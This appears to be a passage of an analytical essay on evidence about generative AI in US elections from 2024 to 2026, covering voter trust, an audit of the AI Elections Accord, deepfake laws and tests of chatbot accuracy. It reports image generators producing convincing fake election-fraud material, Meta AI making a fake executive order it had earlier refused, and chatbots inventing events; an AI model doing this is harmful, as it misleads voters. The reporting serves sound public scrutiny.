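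Three other groups that kept such lists had fewer than 100 examples each. A team at Purdue University, which also counted posts by ordinary users, had just under 500, going back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues wanted platforms to add a yes-or-no field to their advertising data showing whether AI was involved. This would take little work and be very useful for counting the advertisements, but it wouldn't show how many voters they persuaded.

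Measuring effects on votes is much harder. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple experiment would need almost four million people who saw a fake, and as many who did not, to have a good chance of detecting that it changed one viewer's vote in a thousand. It would also be unethical to show millions of voters a false video of a real candidate. To avoid influencing a real election, Schiff and colleagues used politicians who were neither in office nor running.

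### Whether AI is eroding trust

The Center anticipated the objection that nobody had found an election result changed by AI. It replied that "focusing only on what is immediately measurable ignores the deeper threat to democracy". That is partly fair, since harm can be real before anyone measures it. But the Center also wrote that 2024 had shown AI "already eroding the information ecosystem", and a claim about what has already happened needs evidence. The Center offered the robocall and the chatbots' errors, which are evidence that false material circulated but not that it made people trust elections less.

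Trust in elections can collapse even when the results stand. Trump's false claims of fraud after 2020 convinced many Republicans that Biden had stolen the election, though the result did not change and the claims had no help from generative AI. Norden told Hendrix that most Americans had assumed their elections worked until the subject became politicised. He blamed the change on conspiracy theories on social media and a president who repeats falsehoods.

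The premise that AI fakes cause such a loss of trust has no direct evidence behind it. The study that best supports the Center is a small German experiment from 2024, which Simon and Altay describe. People who had seen deepfakes found media of every kind less credible, even after the researchers told them that the content was fake. In a much larger study, Schiff and colleagues found that trust in the media was no lower when a politician made a false claim of misinformation than when the politician said nothing. They cautioned that years of such claims might reduce trust even if a single one does not. Only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no response from the politician trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall.

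A 2025 analysis that combined studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries found that people were good at telling true news from false but tended to be too sceptical of true news. Liars can exploit this kind of error, but the analysis does not attribute this scepticism to AI.

Polls point to other causes. The Pew Research Center found that 88 percent of voters thought the 2024 elections had been run well, up from 59 percent in 2020. Among Trump's voters, the figure rose from 21 to 93 percent. Their trust evidently depended on whether Trump won. AI might still have lowered trust a little, but these increases are not what we should expect if trust in elections were generally eroding.

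Trust in the news media did fall. Gallup found in September 2025 that 28 percent of Americans trusted newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully and fairly, the lowest figure it had recorded. But trust had already dropped to 32 percent in 2016, when almost nobody had heard of deepfakes.

By 2026 the Center had tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories about elections. Norden told Hendrix that every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. This surprised Norden, who had expected them to agree eventually. Half of the answers contained an error or a bad citation, and the chatbots were poor at recognising AI-made images, so they are unreliable for checking a politician's claim that a real photograph is fake. Still, a person who asks a chatbot whether voting machines are rigged will probably be told that they are not, which could strengthen trust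 in elections.

Simon and Altay also raised the possibility that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. Goldstein and Lohn's point about warnings is a reason to take this seriously. In April 2026, experts told The American Prospect that it had never been more important for voters to check political media carefully (*American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*). This is sensible advice, but liars can more easily persuade voters who learn to be suspicious without learning how to check.

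## The companies' pledge, the proposed laws and the test of 2026

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and other technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge against the deceptive use of AI in elections. Twenty companies signed at the launch, and the total later reached 27. The Brennan Center reviewed whether the companies had kept their pledge, and in that review it called the AI threat "far from overstated".

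The pledge, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that falsely show candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It leaves out written text, so it did not apply to Grok's false ballot deadlines. The companies made eight commitments that ran to the end of 2024, mostly in cautious language such as "seeking to detect" and "working toward".

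The Brennan Center (2024) welcomed the pledge but complained that nobody could enforce it or measure progress under it. It asked each company to report monthly on things like how much AI content it had removed and how many people it employed to find it.

### What the audit measured

In February 2025 the Center published an audit of what the companies had reported. The companies had three chances to report in 2024. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May, the accord's website published progress updates in September, and the Center wrote to all 27 companies in December.

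For each of these occasions, the Center's staff rated every commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and exempted companies from commitments that did not apply to their products. They then gave each company a composite score based on its best rating for each commitment across the three occasions. The staff explained in the Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that they assumed good faith and did not check any claim against outside information.

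Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, shows how this worked. It answered Warner and sent an update to the website, but did not reply to the Center, which counted as "not met" on all eight commitments. The Brennan Center rated it as follows:

| Commitment | Letter to Warner | Website update | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to reduce the risk | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
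| Assess its own models | Met | Met | Met |
| Detect deceptive content | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Act on what it detects | Met | Met | Met |
| Share methods with other companies | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Be open with the public | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Work with outside experts | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Educate the public | Not met | Not met | Not met |

On openness, Anthropic said in its letter only that it had been sharing its election work with policymakers and civil society groups, which the staff found too vague. In its update, the company cited test results it had published in June, which earned the better rating. On detection, the letter was more detailed than the update, so the composite used the letter's rating. A company could therefore send Warner a thorough letter in May, do nothing during the autumn campaign, and keep a high score.

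The staff also granted exemptions unevenly. They excused Arm, which designs computer chips, from four commitments but excused Anthropic from none, although the accord covers only audio, video and images and Anthropic's Claude mainly writes text.

ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall, earned "met" on six of the eight commitments for its letter to Warner. The letter described a safeguard against cloning the voices of active candidates, among other measures. The Center did not test whether the safeguard worked. The audit measured how fully companies described their conduct, which clearly favors those with good lawyers and large policy departments.

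The results were poor even by this generous standard. The Brennan Center found that 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the Center. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times. Almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and some of these companies may have acted without reporting it.

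Companies addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments on average, or about 5.3. That leaves about 2.7 unaddressed, but the Center reported 2.5. The Center did not explain the difference, though it may have excluded commitments that did not apply to some companies.

The Center concluded that voluntary promises cannot replace regulation. The audit shows that most signatories failed to demonstrate that they had kept their promises, even though one of those promises was openness. It can't show whether the accord reduced the number of deepfakes in 2024. For any future accord, the Center wanted standard reports and independent audits, paid for by the companies through a common fund.

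### The proposed laws and the First Amendment

Panditharatne and colleagues published their policy agenda on the same day as the audit. Several of its proposals respond to the kinds of incidents the Center saw in 2024, though some fit better than others.

Under the proposed laws, candidates, parties and other political groups would have to label manipulated media that would give a reasonable viewer a significantly different understanding of what happened. Large platforms would have to detect and label some of the remaining political fakes. The requirement for campaigns would probably not have covered the fake Harris video, because a satirist made it, but the requirement for platforms might have.

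They also proposed to ban people from knowingly spreading, within 60 days of an election, deepfakes that are likely to stop others from voting, such as false footage of a closed polling place. The robocall would have fallen within that period, but New Hampshire already had a law against voter suppression, and a jury acquitted Kramer of violating it.

Panditharatne and colleagues wanted Congress to end an exception that allows some recorded political calls to landlines without the recipient's consent. They also wanted the FCC to finish stricter consent rules for AI-generated calls. These changes would do more to restrain campaigns that try to obey the law than callers who fake their caller ID.

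Bans on deliberate deception would not cover a mistake like Grok's false deadlines, but the liability proposals might. Panditharatne and colleagues wanted developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to voters. They also asked Congress to consider clarifying that Section 230, the 1996 provision that generally protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts, does not protect companies that offer generative AI.

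The disclosure proposal is less dramatic and probably more useful. It would require AI developers and platforms to publish how many political deepfakes their products make or carry, and how they use watermarks. This would give researchers some of the data on exposure that nobody had in 2024.

Congress has passed no law on election deepfakes, so states have passed their own. Twenty-nine had one in effect by August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas prohibit political deepfakes for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland prohibits them all year. The other 26 require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Courts have permanently blocked the laws of two other states, California and Hawaii, for violating the First Amendment.

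The proposed laws face a constitutional difficulty because American law gives political speech its strongest protection. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. A state that restricts political speech because of its content must show that the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling purpose. A law that covers deepfakes of candidates in general also covers satire, and a label large enough for everyone to notice can ruin a joke. The proposed ban on fakes that stop people voting is easier to defend, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

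Even without the First Amendment, the definitions would be hard to write. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) describes an AI-generated video that the National Republican Senatorial Committee released in March 2026. It shows Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, standing in front of a flag and reading out his old tweets. He wrote the tweets but never read them aloud in that setting, so lawyers could argue at length about whether the video gives viewers a significantly different understanding of his speech.

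Texas also shows the limits of a ban. The Republican video came out long before the period when the state prohibits deepfakes. The Russian video of Talarico appeared two weeks before the election, but its makers had little reason to fear prosecution in Texas.

### Provenance data and California's second attempt

California's AI Transparency Act, which does not mention elections, requires companies to attach provenance data to the images, video and audio that their AI systems generate, and to offer the public a free tool that detects it. An October 2025 amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the duties apply to systems with more than a million monthly users and exclude text. Legislators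 are already considering changes to several of the requirements.

The act does not have to decide which political speech is deceptive, because its rule applies to images whatever they show. But provenance data helps voters only if it stays attached to the file and somebody checks it. In 2024 the Brennan Center called the most widely used kind trivially easy to remove. Norden told Hendrix that the act lets each company use a mark that other companies' tools cannot read. A voter with a suspicious image might therefore have to try several detectors.

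Compliance was patchy at first. The publication Indicator examined 13 companies for its article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* and concluded that the tools needed work. Compliance Week, citing that investigation, reported that several platforms did not yet have a detection tool.

Chatbots could do this checking, since many people already ask them whether a picture is real. But most chatbots were not checking for the new labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

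### How AI systems performed in 2026

The Center ran its own tests of AI systems between February and August 2026. Six chatbots rejected every election conspiracy theory but often got details wrong: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. One in three of their answers had a factual error, and one in three had a broken link or misleading citation. Many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Some of the factual errors were small. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. An error like this could give a suspicious reader an excuse to dismiss the whole answer, but it is much less harmful than endorsing the theory.

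Images were a more serious problem. All six image generators the Center tested produced convincing false election material, including pictures of ballot fraud and official memos. Most chatbots failed to recognise such fakes, even those made by the same product. Some made up an event and said the picture showed it.

The Center repeated the image tests in October, and Ahmed reported the changes:

- OpenAI improved. ChatGPT now answered requests for fake evidence of election fraud with obvious cartoons, whereas in the spring it had sometimes produced realistic images.
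- Google got worse. Gemini's images no longer carried a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Its pictures were also more realistic.
- Meta got worse. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, with some garbled text.
- The other three changed little.

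*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) has a title that overstates these results, since only two of the six models had become more permissive. But it is a bad sign that two large companies weakened their protections just before an election, more than two years after both had signed the accord. OpenAI's change shows that a company can fix much of this when it chooses to.

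The tests did not cover ordinary questions about how to vote. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined those in June. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states, half in English and half in Spanish. Three-quarters of the questions were ones that a voter might ask about registration, identification or mail ballots. The rest repeated false or misleading claims about elections. This is how often the models answered the practical questions accurately and completely:

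| Model | In English | Fall in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 points |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 points |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | More than 20 points |

Overall, 71 percent of the English answers and 55 percent of the Spanish ones met the standard. Many of the others failed because they left something out, such as a deadline. About 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and two from Muse Spark put Election Day on 4 November instead of 3 November. The models did well against false claims, as they had in the Center's study, and none endorsed one more than 4 percent of the time in English.

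These figures probably exaggerate how badly chatbots do across the country, because ISD chose states with recent changes to their election rules or a history of controversy. It also asked each question only once and, except for Meta's model, did not use the apps that voters use. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that answers about voting procedures were generally accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). The two studies' results are closer than they look, because ISD's English figure rises to about 88 percent if incomplete but correct answers count as accurate. Greene also found that accuracy was lower in Spanish, so the weakness in Spanish appears to be real.

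An error rate of even 5 percent is too high for a question such as whether a voter needs to bring identification. The damage depends on how many people ask chatbots such questions. The Pew Research Center found that only 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, but that is roughly 20 million people. The figure may leave out people who read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as a chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues noted that 60 percent of Americans report reading such summaries.

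### The November midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the previous cycle, and 90 percent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. That figure is so low that the earlier count probably missed some spending, but no plausible correction would remove most of the increase.

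The total includes a lot of material that could not deceive anyone. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes an advertisement for Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, that is an animated political cartoon of his opponent shovelling money into a furnace and inflating a hot air balloon with his breath. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Texas, was more misleading when she used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her advertisements. Donald Trump had falsely accused Kamala Harris of doing this in 2024, and the next politician to make such an accusation will be able to cite a real example.

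After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had failed to persuade voters. Talarico won in Texas although he was among the most deepfaked candidates in the country. Republicans used AI the most and lost heavily, and their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use it.

This is good evidence against the idea that large numbers of deepfakes can decide a national election, but it does not show that the advertisements had no effect. The president's party usually does badly in midterms. Without AI, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if voters disliked its use. Nobody has published a comparison of similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements.

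The more alarming scenarios did not occur either. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, based on monitoring that was not specific to AI, found that the results had raised tensions within political communities online but not led to disruptive activity. By 26 October NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, 14 of them alleging fraud, but it did not establish how many involved AI.

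Campaigns also began to use chatbots to talk to voters, which the Center had warned about in 2023. Bayar (2026) writes in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse. The chatbots deserve more attention than the advertisements because they can be persuasive and outsiders cannot easily see what each voter was told.

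The Center expected 2026 to be worse than 2024. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also warned in *AI and Elections* (2026) that AI's harmful effects might fully arrive that year. AI use rose by a wide margin, as predicted. The Russian video of Talarico and the chatbots that repeated its accusation give some support to the prediction of greater effects, but as of late November nobody had shown that AI changed the result of any race.
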